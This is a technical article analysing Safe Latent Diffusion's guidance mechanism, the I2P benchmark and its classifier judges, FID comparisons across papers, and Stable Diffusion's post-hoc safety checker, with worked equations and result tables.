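The Weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood but not severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in an oil painting. For prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, such as a dress.

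The Max configuration is outside the ranges that Schramowski and colleagues otherwise recommend for the threshold (0 to 0.03), the safety guidance scale (100 to 3,000) and the warm-up. They intend it for sensitive uses, such as software for children, and advise also running Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the finished image.

Hugging Face uses Medium as the default, with 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. It has since deprecated the software. People can still use it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes.

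Researchers still compare new methods with Safe Latent Diffusion, but not always at one of the four settings. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) takes its values from the public code for Dynamic Negative Guidance: a threshold of 0.04, a safety guidance scale of 100, very little momentum ($s_m = 0.1$, $\beta_m = 0.2$) and no warm-up. Results reported for "Safe Latent Diffusion" in two papers may therefore come from safeguards of quite different strength.

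### One element worked through

This example uses the same numbers as the one for the negative prompt: $e_0 = 0.10$, $e_p = 0.30$, $e_s = 0.35$ and $s = 7.5$. It assumes the Medium setting, a completed warm-up and, for simplicity, no momentum.

The difference $e_p - e_s$ is $-0.05$, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the element passes the test. Multiplying the size of the difference by 1,000 gives 50, and clipping reduces this to $m = 1$. The concept direction is $0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$, and so is the correction. The guided value becomes

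$$0.10 + 7.5 \times (0.30 - 0.10 - 0.25) = -0.275$$

instead of the 1.60 that the prompt alone would give. With the misprinted "max", the scale would be 50, the correction 12.5 and the guided value about $-92$. The noise itself almost always lies between $-3$ and 3, so a value of $-92$ would wreck the image.

Now let $e_s$ be 0.05. The prompt raises this element and the safety concept lowers it. The difference is 0.25, so the element fails the test and the guided value stays at 1.60. The method gives the desired result in both cases.

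The trouble starts when every sign is flipped. With $e_0 = -0.10$, $e_p = -0.30$ and $e_s = -0.35$, the prompt and the safety concept again push the same way, and the safety concept again pushes slightly harder. But $e_p - e_s$ is now $+0.05$, which is above the threshold, so the sampler makes no correction. Flipping the harmless case causes the opposite mistake:

| $e_0$ | $e_p$ | $e_s$ | $e_p - e_s$ | $m$ | Prompt alone | With the correction |
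|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | $-0.05$ | 1 | 1.60 | $-0.275$ |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| $-0.10$ | $-0.30$ | $-0.35$ | 0.05 | 0 | $-1.60$ | $-1.60$ |
| $-0.10$ | $-0.30$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.25$ | 1 | $-1.60$ | $-1.975$ |

In the last row the prompt already leads away from the safety concept, and the sampler pushes the element further still.

The sign of an element is arbitrary. If Stable Diffusion's developers had reversed the sign of one of the four numbers in each cell and adjusted the decoder and denoising network to match, the model would make exactly the same pictures, but Safe Latent Diffusion would correct different elements, because its test only checks which of two predictions is larger. To be unaffected by such a reversal, the test would have to compare the directions $e_p - e_0$ and $e_s - e_0$, for instance by checking whether they have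 the same sign.

A positive threshold reduces this inconsistency slightly. At Medium, an element passes whenever the two predictions are within 0.01 of each other, whichever is larger, so mirror-image cases are treated the same if the prompt and the safety concept nearly agree. At Max, the threshold of 1.0 removes the inconsistency by letting almost every element pass, which gives up the selection. The third row of the table would then be $+0.275$, the exact mirror of the first.

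### Nearly an on/off mask

The formula for $m$ allows any value between 0 and 1, but intermediate values are rare. At Medium, the scale reaches 1 as soon as the two predictions differ by 0.001. If the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, only 1.6% of them would be smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. Nearly every element then has a scale of exactly 0 or 1, so the scale works as a mask.

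So $s_S$ matters much less than its range from 200 to 5,000 suggests. Schramowski and colleagues say that a larger value only increases the number of elements set to 1, so they see no harm in large values. The settings differ in strength because of the threshold, the warm-up and the momentum. The table below shows these effects, calculated for a run of 50 steps with the same assumed bell curve for the share of elements that pass the test.

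| Setting | Steps with correction | Difference at which $m$ reaches 1 | Elements that pass the test | Most that momentum can multiply the correction by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35 | 0.005 | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 40 | 0.001 | 58% | 1.43 |
| Strong | 43 | 0.0005 | 69% | 2 |
| Max | 50 | 0.0002 | 100% | 2 |

The bell curve is only an illustration, and real differences will vary with the prompt and the step, but the 50% at Weak doesn't depend on the curve's width. If $e_p$ is larger than $e_s$ about as often as it is smaller, half the elements pass at a threshold of zero. That should be roughly true for a prompt unrelated to the safety concept, such as one for a landscape. The test therefore can't leave a harmless image entirely uncorrected, as Concept Removal Guidance does when its score stays below the threshold. This is consistent with Yu and Moon's criticism that the mask spreads over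 parts of the image unrelated to the unwanted content.

If a user enters the safety concept word for word as the prompt, the two predictions are identical at every element and every step, so $e_p - e_s$ and $m$ are both zero and the image gets no correction. This is more a curiosity than a practical attack, since even the smallest difference in wording should move most elements past 0.001. Still, in the unclipped range, the correction is weakest where the prompt matches the unwanted content best, when it should be strongest.

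### The relation to a negative prompt

With the mask on everywhere and no momentum, $\gamma_i$ is simply $e_s - e_0$. Putting this into the final update gives

$$e = e_0 + s\big(e_p - e_0 - (e_s - e_0)\big) = e_0 + s(e_p - e_s)$$

Jain and colleagues later found this variant of the negative prompt to be much more robust against adversarial prompts. It differs from the standard negative prompt only in its first term, which is $e_0$ instead of $e_s$.

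Schramowski and colleagues observed in their images that Max often behaves much like a negative prompt. This follows from the derivation, because the mask in Max is active almost everywhere from the first step. The two become less similar once momentum has built up. At $s = 7.5$, a negative prompt subtracts 6.5 times the concept direction, while Max can subtract up to 15 times that direction.

The methods differ more at the weaker settings. A negative prompt changes every element from the start, and Schramowski and colleagues object that the result always differs a lot from the original image. They also want to keep the negative prompt free for users, who use it for ordinary purposes such as avoiding blurry pictures.

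In MindSpore Lab's code, a user's negative prompt replaces the empty text, so its prediction, $e_n$, replaces $e_0$ throughout. Where the mask is on and there is no momentum, the result is $e_n + s(e_p - e_s)$, so the negative prompt does not appear in the term that $s$ multiplies. Entering "clothes" as a negative prompt to get round the safeguard would therefore have little effect at those elements, but it would still have its full effect wherever the mask is off.

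### How much momentum adds

Suppose the mask stays on for an element and its concept direction holds steady, so that $m(e_s - e_0)$ has the same value $g$ at every step. The running average $\nu$ then climbs until it equals the correction $\gamma$, and the formula for the correction becomes $\gamma = g + s_m\gamma$. Solving for $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma = \frac{g}{1 - s_m}$$

Momentum can therefore increase the correction by a factor of up to 2 at Strong and Max, where $s_m$ is 0.5, and up to 1.43 at Medium. An $s_m$ of 0.8 would allow a factor of 5, which may help explain why Schramowski and colleagues recommend no more than 0.5. These are upper limits because a real concept direction changes from step to step.

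Both momentum settings affect how quickly the correction approaches its limit. Substituting the correction into the update rule shows that each step multiplies the gap between the average and its limit by $\beta_m + (1-\beta_m)s_m$, which is 0.58 at Medium and 0.85 at Strong and Max.

The average builds up during the warm-up, so Medium's first applied correction is already 1.43 times the plain correction. In the worked example, under a constant push, this makes the first guided value about $-1.08$ instead of $-0.275$. Strong starts at 1.68 times after its seven warm-up steps. Max has no warm-up, so it starts with the plain correction and takes about 14 steps to reach 1.9 times.

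Momentum also causes corrections outside the current mask, because the sampler adds $s_m\nu_i$ to every element, including those that fail the test at the current step. At Strong, if an element has been pushed steadily for many steps, it still receives a correction of $0.5 \times 2g = g$ on the first step where it fails. This is as much as it would receive if it had passed and there were no momentum. If it keeps failing, the correction five steps later is still 44% of that. An element can therefore still be corrected well after the prompt has stopped leading towards the safety concept there.

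### Computing cost

Safe Latent Diffusion needs three noise predictions per step instead of the two that classifier-free guidance needs, so 50 steps take 150 predictions rather than 100. The comparisons, clipping and momentum are arithmetic on 16,384 numbers, which takes almost no time compared with running the network. The text encoder processes the safety concept only once.

MindSpore Lab's code puts three copies of the latent into one batch so that the network processes them together. The extra time per image then depends on how much spare capacity the processor has. For Concept Removal Guidance, the third prediction increased the time per image by about 50%.

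The code computes the safety-concept prediction $e_s$ even during the warm-up, because momentum is calculated from it. Weak uses no momentum, so at that setting the sampler could skip $e_s$ for the first 15 steps and get the same image from 135 predictions.

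## Safe Latent Diffusion: what the tests measured

Schramowski and colleagues tested their method in 2022 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The percentages describe that model and are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the test. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) repeats the full procedure on newer models, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) uses the same prompts on models that finish an image in four steps.

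### Where the test prompts came from

The team first tried RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models. Those prompts don't describe anything visible, and the resulting images mostly showed jumbled letters. So the team built its own set, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), from prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion.

I2P covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For these, Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 search phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "drug use". They entered each phrase into Lexica, an online gallery that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

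Lexica's search uses CLIP to compare the search phrase with the images rather than their prompts. A prompt therefore entered I2P because it had already produced an image resembling a phrase such as "bullying", regardless of the prompt's wording.

Few of the prompts contain offensive language, so a filter that looks for bad words would let nearly all of them through. Perspective API, a service that scores the toxicity of text, rated only 1.5% of them toxic, and a prompt's score was a poor predictor of how many inappropriate images it produced. The score mainly reflects how rude or insulting a text is, so a prompt that describes a corpse or a naked body in polite words can still score low.

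The search selected prompts by their earlier results, so the rates on I2P are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The set also suits Stable Diffusion better than other models. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), three of whom helped create I2P, concede in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* that it may not generalize to other users and models. The category labels are also rough because they come from the search phrases. *PromptGuard* (2025) reports several wrong labels, re-sorts the prompts with GPT-4o and leaves out the sexual ones as too low in quality.

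Of the 20 terms in the safety concept, 14 also appear word for word among the search phrases the team used to find the I2P prompts. This overlap between the safeguard and the test probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

### Two classifiers as judges

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 47,030 in each setting. That is too many to check by hand, so they used two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it.

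*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced the Q16 classifier. The name refers to a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, whose question 16 asks about content that might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 uses CLIP to turn an image into a vector, then compares that vector with two others, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. Training adjusts only those two vectors.

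The training images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 images that 2,716 people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Images with an average rating below 2.5 served as inappropriate examples and those above 3.5 as acceptable ones. The Q16 classifier sorted held-out images from these two groups with 96.3% accuracy. That test left out the 43% of images with ratings in between, which are harder to classify.

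Q16's developers meant it as a first pass over large datasets, with people checking the results, and deliberately made it cautious. When they ran it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it flagged 40,501. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. In the I2P test, nobody checked Q16's results, so every false alarm counted against the image model.

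Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet alongside Q16 to detect nudity, because Q16's training images contained almost no explicit nudity. They counted only exposed genitalia, so their nudity figures leave out other provocative images.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared such classifiers with human labels on about 10,000 images, roughly half of them from Lexica. Q16 and NudeNet together reached an F1 score of 0.665, where 1 would mean flagging every unsafe image and no safe one. In the hate category, Q16 flagged 16.6% of safe images and missed 30.6% of unsafe ones. NudeNet did worse on generated images than on real photographs, and nudity in an artistic style often escaped detection. The human labels are also uncertain, since the three annotators agreed only moderately.

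The I2P test uses CLIP in three places: Lexica's search, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Q16. The test could entirely miss a kind of harmful picture that CLIP fails to recognise, because the search would be less likely to find prompts for it, the guidance would be less likely to steer away from it, and Q16 would be less likely to flag it.

### The results on I2P

The table gives the percentage of images that at least one of the two classifiers flagged.

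| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
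| All prompts | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Safe Latent Diffusion clearly reduces unwanted content, and each stronger setting removes more. A plain negative prompt is much more effective than the Weak setting and about as effective as Medium, the default. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts are less effective than their method, but this is true only of the Strong and Max settings.

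Yu and Moon repeated the test on the same model with four classifiers and averaged their rates. The averages were 25.16% without a safeguard, 14.68% with a negative prompt, and 19.45%, 15.27%, 11.56% and 9.97% from Weak to Max. The order is the same as before, with the negative prompt again slightly better than Medium, but the reduction at Max is 60% instead of 77%. Averaging doesn't make the measurement much more reliable. On 400 images labelled by people, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, one of the four classifiers, agreed with the human label 59.0% of the time, and another of the four agreed 73.5% of the time.

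The method did less well on prompts from another source. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion on CoPro, a prompt set with the same seven categories, and found that it reduced the share of images flagged only from 22.3% to 17.0%. Human annotators judged 18.3% of the guided images unsafe, so the classifier's total was about right. The overlap between the safety concept and I2P's search phrases may explain part of the difference, but the settings may also contribute.

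Schramowski and colleagues also estimated the worst result someone would get from trying 25 I2P prompts and generating ten images for each. Without a safeguard, the worst prompt would have 96% of its images flagged on average. The figure was 72% with the Strong setting and 60% with Max.

This last figure means the flags must cluster on certain prompts. If the classifiers flagged each image at random with a probability of 9%, the worst of 25 prompts would have about three flagged images in ten, not six. Either the classifiers repeatedly misclassify the same subjects, as Q16 did with gas masks, or the guidance repeatedly fails on the same prompts. Schramowski and colleagues mostly blame Q16. Brack and colleagues, who saw the same pattern with other safeguards, attribute the pattern to outlier prompts that still frequently produce inappropriate images.

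### What the remaining 9% hides

Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-positive rate at roughly 9%, the same as the share of images flagged at the Max setting. They assume that most of the images flagged at that setting are harmless. (Their text calls these "false negatives", an obvious slip for "false positives".) If they are right, the test can't measure any further improvement, because about 9% of images would be flagged even with a perfect safeguard.

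False alarms also make the other differences look smaller than they are. If $p$ is the true share of inappropriate images, $d$ the share of these that the classifiers catch, and $f$ the share of harmless images that they flag by mistake, then the measured share is

$$m = dp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives $(m-f)/(d-f)$. The next table applies this to the overall results, assuming the classifiers catch every inappropriate image ($d = 1$).

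| Setting | Measured share | True share if $f$ = 9% | True share if $f$ = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39% | 33% | 36% |
| Weak | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| Medium | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Strong | 13% | 4% | 9% |
| Max | 9% | 0% | 5% |

If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of acceptable images, Strong removes 87% of the inappropriate ones, although the measured share falls by only two thirds. If they wrongly flag 4%, Strong removes 74%, and one image in twenty is still inappropriate at Max. The classifiers also miss some inappropriate images, so the true share of inappropriate images could be higher than these estimates.

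The false-positive rate may not have been as high as 9% in every category. At Max, only 6% of images were flagged for sexual content and for illegal activity, so the false-positive rate there can hardly have been higher than that. Brack and colleagues later ran I2P on 11 models with the same two classifiers. MultiFusion with semantic guidance, a method related to Safe Latent Diffusion, had the best result, with 4% flagged overall and 1% for sexual content. MultiFusion uses the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a stronger text encoder. Its images may simply contain fewer things that Q16 wrongly flags, but its result shows that 9% is not a fixed lower limit of the test.

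Some of the failures at Max are certainly real, because Yu and Moon show images from that setting that are still unsafe. Some of these images look very different from the unguided image but contain similar content. Yu and Moon blame the broad mask, which can replace one unsafe scene with another.

The rerun by Brack and colleagues also shows how much the measurements can vary. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a safeguard, they found 38% overall, close to the original 39%, but 29% for sexual content, compared with 35% originally. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one safeguard is better than another.

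### The test with 50 countries

Schramowski and colleagues also reran their "[country] body" prompts with guidance at the Strong setting. The share of nude images for Japan fell from over 75% to 12.0%, and the average across all 50 countries from 35% to 9.25%.

Guidance reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Schramowski and colleagues ranked the countries by their share of nude images, first without guidance and then with it. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation, so the countries with the most nude images before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards. This is to be expected from the method, because the safety concept contains the word "nudity" but nothing about nationality.

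### Guidance compared with filtered training data

Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers had removed sexual images from its training data, which allowed a comparison between guidance and data filtering. The table shows the percentage of flagged images for both versions. The I2P rows use the Max setting.

| Test | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4, guided | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
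| "[country] body" | 36 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| I2P, sexual content | 35 | 6 | 29 | 5 |
| I2P, all prompts | 39 | 9 | 40 | 10 |

Filtering worked well on the country prompts but poorly on I2P, where it lowered the share for sexual content by only six percentage points. It didn't lower the overall rate, since the developers hadn't filtered out violence or hate. Schramowski and colleagues report that guidance and filtering work best together. The figures support this for nudity, but not for I2P as a whole, where the guided version 2.0 did no better than the guided version 1.4. The two versions also differ in their text encoders and in other training data, so filtering may not explain every difference.

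Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unwanted images from the training data, because guidance may not be able to steer a model away from content it was never trained on. Guidance still worked on version 2.0, whose training data was strictly filtered, reducing sexual content to 5%. Brack and colleagues got a similar result with semantic guidance, which reduced sexual content to 4% on version 2.0 and 5% on version 1.4.

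### Whether the images got worse

Schramowski and colleagues claim that their method does not harm image quality or how well images match their prompts. They tested this with a survey and by computing FID on 30,000 images generated from COCO captions. FID rose from 14.43 without safety guidance to 18.76 at the Max setting, which they call a slight increase. The match between image and prompt, measured with CLIP, hardly changed.

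The survey used ten images for each of the 200 prompts in the DrawBench collection, generated at each of the four settings. Three paid online workers compared each guided image with its unguided counterpart and could prefer either one or say they were indifferent. At every setting, workers rated the guided image as better or equal in quality in 62% to 64% of judgements, and as better or equal in matching the prompt in 59% to 61%.

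Schramowski and colleagues take this to mean that people slightly prefer the guided images. But the 63% rated "better or equal" includes ties, and people preferred the unguided image in the other 37% of judgements. They therefore preferred the guided images overall only if ties made up less than 26% of judgements. If 40% were ties, for example, people would have preferred the guided image only 23% of the time.

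The team's breakdown suggests a preference for guided images at the stronger settings, while more people were indifferent at weaker ones. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that the guidance made some pictures more cheerful, such as by showing happy pets. If so, people liked the change in content, and their preference is weak evidence of whether the guidance damaged the images.

Yu and Moon measured FID again for all four settings, also on COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4:

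| Setting | FID, Schramowski and colleagues | Rise | FID, Yu and Moon | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14.43 | – | 19.36 | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 1.38 | 20.65 | 1.29 |
| Medium | 16.90 | 2.47 | 22.51 | 3.15 |
| Strong | 18.28 | 3.85 | 25.83 | 6.47 |
| Max | 18.76 | 4.33 | 33.85 | 14.49 |

*Decoupled Safety Control* gives 25.04 without a safeguard and 36.47 with Safe Latent Diffusion, a rise of 11.43.

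### Why FID values differ between papers

All three papers measured FID for the unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, yet they report 14.43, 19.36 and 25.04. Most of the disagreement about absolute values therefore comes from the way FID works, not from safety guidance.

To calculate FID, software feeds real and generated images into Inception-V3, a network for classifying photographs, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$), and combines them:

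$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With few images, the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are imprecise, and these errors make the two sets look further apart than they are. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that FID rises linearly with $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, and that the slope differs between models. In a test on medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) found that one generator's average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew twentyfold.

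*Decoupled Safety Control* reports FID on both the first 10,000 COCO images and all 30,000. With the larger sample, FID falls from 32.68 to 26.54 when its method is added to Safe Latent Diffusion, and from 20.95 to 17.14 when it is added to another safeguard, SAFREE. Because the drop is 6.1 points in one case and 3.8 in the other, no fixed correction can convert one paper's values into another's.

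The software that computes FID also affects the score. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), FID is very sensitive to which copy of Inception-V3 the software uses, because programming libraries supply versions with different weights. Libraries also differ in how they resize images for the network, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) cites work showing that these differences can change the score greatly.

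Comparing FID within one paper is safer because every method is evaluated the same way. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that halving the sample from 50,000 to 25,000 images raised FID by about 0.66 for every method tested, so their ranking didn't change. The useful figures are therefore the increases in FID within each paper.

Yu and Moon's results nearly match those of Schramowski and colleagues on Weak and Medium, where the rise is small. The results differ on Strong and most of all on Max, where Yu and Moon found a rise more than three times as large. Their result fits the mechanism better. The original figures suggest that Max changes the images hardly more than Strong does, which would be surprising because Max corrects almost every element from the first step. Yu and Moon also found that the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.288 at Max, so the images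 matched their prompts less well.

A higher FID doesn't prove that people would find the images worse. If guidance makes the pictures more cheerful, their statistics move away from those of real photographs even when each picture looks fine. Still, a user with a harmless prompt wants the picture it describes, and the claim of no adverse effect doesn't hold for the Max setting.

Yu and Moon later found that a negative prompt changes images about as much as Safe Latent Diffusion does at its Strong setting, so their figures also do not support the objection that a negative prompt changes images more. They compared guided and unguided images for the I2P prompts using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The average was 0.17 for Weak, 0.34 for Medium, 0.45 for Strong, 0.56 for Max and 0.45 for the negative prompt. Strong leaves fewer unsafe images than the negative prompt (11.56%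 against 14.68%), but its FID on harmless captions is slightly worse (25.83 against 24.69).

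## Stable Diffusion's safety checker: filtering finished images

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a filter that does not alter the denoising process. The sampler generates an image from the prompt as usual, and a classifier then inspects the finished image. The user receives either that image unchanged or no image. Strong safety guidance, by contrast, removes most unwanted content but also changes harmless images.

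### How the checker decides

The checker first runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into a vector $v$. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. In the code that Hugging Face distributes, the score for concept $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{v\cdot c_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert} - \tau_k + a$$

where $c_k$ is the stored vector, $\tau_k$ is that concept's threshold and $a$ is an adjustment that is normally zero. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the checker flags the image. One version of the code then sets every pixel to zero, so the user gets a black image. Another only reports the match, and the surrounding software has to withhold the picture.

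Before it computes these scores, the checker compares the image with three "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. A match with any of them raises $a$ to 0.01, which makes the checker stricter about the other 17 concepts, but a match alone never causes it to withhold an image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200. Its score is normally $-0.005$, so the image passes, but a special-care match would raise the score to 0.005 and the checker would flag the image.

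According to a comment in the code, operators can raise $a$ to strengthen the filter, though this also flags more harmless images. This control is flawed because a special-care match overwrites $a$ with 0.01. An operator who had raised it to 0.05 would therefore get a weaker filter for images that match a special-care concept.

In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a text for Stable Diffusion's model card, the contributor natolambert explained that the developers set the thresholds by hand and hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Boykis (2022) went through the code and called the tuning "very manual", but could not identify the 17 concepts because only their vectors are public.

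The checker's developers published no error rates either. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* leaves the fields for training data, testing data and metrics blank. It includes a warning from CLIP's developers that CLIP's biases can depend heavily on which categories people choose. The checker's categories are secret, so outsiders can hardly check that choice.

### How often image classifiers are wrong

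Other researchers have since measured the checker's errors. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety*, compared it with newer classifiers using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The images came from three collections: UnsafeDiff, which contains images from four text-to-image models; SMID, whose photographs were also used to train Q16; and UnsafeBench, which contains both real and generated images.

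| Classifier | UnsafeBench | SMID | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.683 | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.625 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.537 | 0.666 | 0.530 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.810 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Multiheaded | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.942 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.320 | 0.263 | 0.358 |

The checker's scores are very low. If every image it flagged on UnsafeBench had been unsafe, an F1 of 0.320 would mean it caught only 19% of the unsafe ones. Much of this is probably because the checker looks for "NSFW" concepts, a label people mostly use for sexual content, while the tests also count violence, hate and other harms.

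Multiheaded and PerspectiveVision each did best on the collection its own developers had built, and much worse on the others. ImageGuard, which Li and colleagues built, is more consistent. They started from a general vision-language model and trained it on human-labelled images from a collection of 68,000. Two annotators judged each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. Training on this data raised the model's F1 on held-out images from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to the network and the training objective added only another 0.02.

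Agreement with human judgement also varies widely between classifiers. On the 400 generated images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human label 59.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a service called Moderation API.

Two classifiers can flag similar shares of a collection but different images. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's checker 2.43% and Llama Guard 3 12.76%. The checker passed 97.9% of the images that LlavaGuard passed, but it flagged the other 2.1%, which make up about 165,000 of the roughly 193,000 images it flagged. The two classifiers therefore had only about 28,000 flagged images in common, about 30% of those that LlavaGuard flagged.

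Some published scores are hard to reproduce. Google reported an F1 of 64.2% for its ShieldGemma 2 classifier on the sexual images in UnsafeBench, but *KidsNanny* (2026) gives 76.68%. Possible reasons include a different threshold, classifier instruction or selection of test images.

Classifiers can miss harmful images both outside and within the categories they cover. *Going PLACES* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2 rated as safe 55.5% of the images that participants in a project in the Global South had identified as harmful. The classifier covered only three categories: violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. This limited coverage can't fully explain the misses, because sexually explicit images were the hardest for it to detect.

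*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or a cheerful poster with unsafe medication advice. Of 500 such images, five dedicated classifiers caught between 1.6% (LlavaGuard) and 44.0% (Shieldstral), and ImageGuard caught 20.4%. GPT-5.4, a general model, caught 62.6% when it judged each image against a broad policy and 90.8% when it checked separate conditions for each kind of misuse. Guidance would probably also work poorly on such images, since a forged record looks much like a genuine one.

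False alarms were rare in that test. Most of the classifiers flagged none of the 200 harmless images, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean withholding 4 million harmless images every week.

When unsafe requests are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections. Suppose 1% of images are unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 0.9% of all images correctly and 1.98% by mistake, so more than two thirds of the images it withholds are harmless.

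### Filtering compared with guidance

| | Filter on the finished image | Safety guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What it works on | The decoded picture | The noisy latent |
| What the user gets | The original picture or none | A picture, possibly altered |
| What a mistake on a harmless prompt looks like | A visible refusal | An unannounced change |
| Extra computing | One run of a classifier per image | One more noise prediction per step |
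| What it needs | A trained classifier | A text, and a model that has learned the concept |

A filter that checks the finished picture can use details, such as small objects and lettering, that don't exist yet in an early latent. It can also take the prompt into account. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the classifier Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. Stable Diffusion's checker receives only the picture. But a filter that runs at the end can't repair anything, so the user loses the whole picture even when only one corner is unsafe.

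When the safety checker returns a black image, the user knows that something went wrong and can try again or complain, which helps the operator notice false alarms. With safety guidance, a user who asked for a battlefield and got soldiers resting in a meadow can't tell whether the model followed the prompt poorly or the guidance changed the image. To find out, someone would have to rerun the prompt from the same starting noise without safety guidance.

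Filtering requires a separate classifier, which the software runs once per image; the model file in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is 1.22 GB. Guidance needs no extra model but adds a third noise prediction to each step. When the filter withholds an image, the computation used to generate it is wasted. If the filter withholds a share $q$ of the images for a prompt, a user who keeps trying needs $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average to get one image. With 50 steps and two noise predictions per step, those attempts take $100/(1-q)$ predictions, while one guided image takes 150. Guidance therefore takes less computation per delivered image if the filter would withhold more than a third of them. For a harmless prompt, where $q$ is close to zero, filtering takes far less.

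A classifier also takes more preparation than safety guidance. Li and colleagues collected and labelled tens of thousands of images for ImageGuard, while an operator can change a safety concept by editing one line of text. But a classifier trained on separate data can recognise things that the image model has learned badly or connects with the wrong words.

### A harmless prompt and a risky one

Given the prompt "a cook slicing beetroot", Stable Diffusion generates a picture with a knife and red juice, just as it would without the checker. If none of the checker's 17 scores is above zero, which is likely for a kitchen scene, the user gets the picture unchanged.

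With Safe Latent Diffusion at the Medium setting, the first ten steps also run as usual. After that, the sampler steers away from a safety concept whose text includes "blood" and "weapons". Roughly half of the latent's elements pass the test for correction even when the prompt is unrelated to the safety concept, and this prompt overlaps with it. The juice may come out paler or the knife may change shape. The picture may still be good, but it will differ from the one the prompt alone would have produced.

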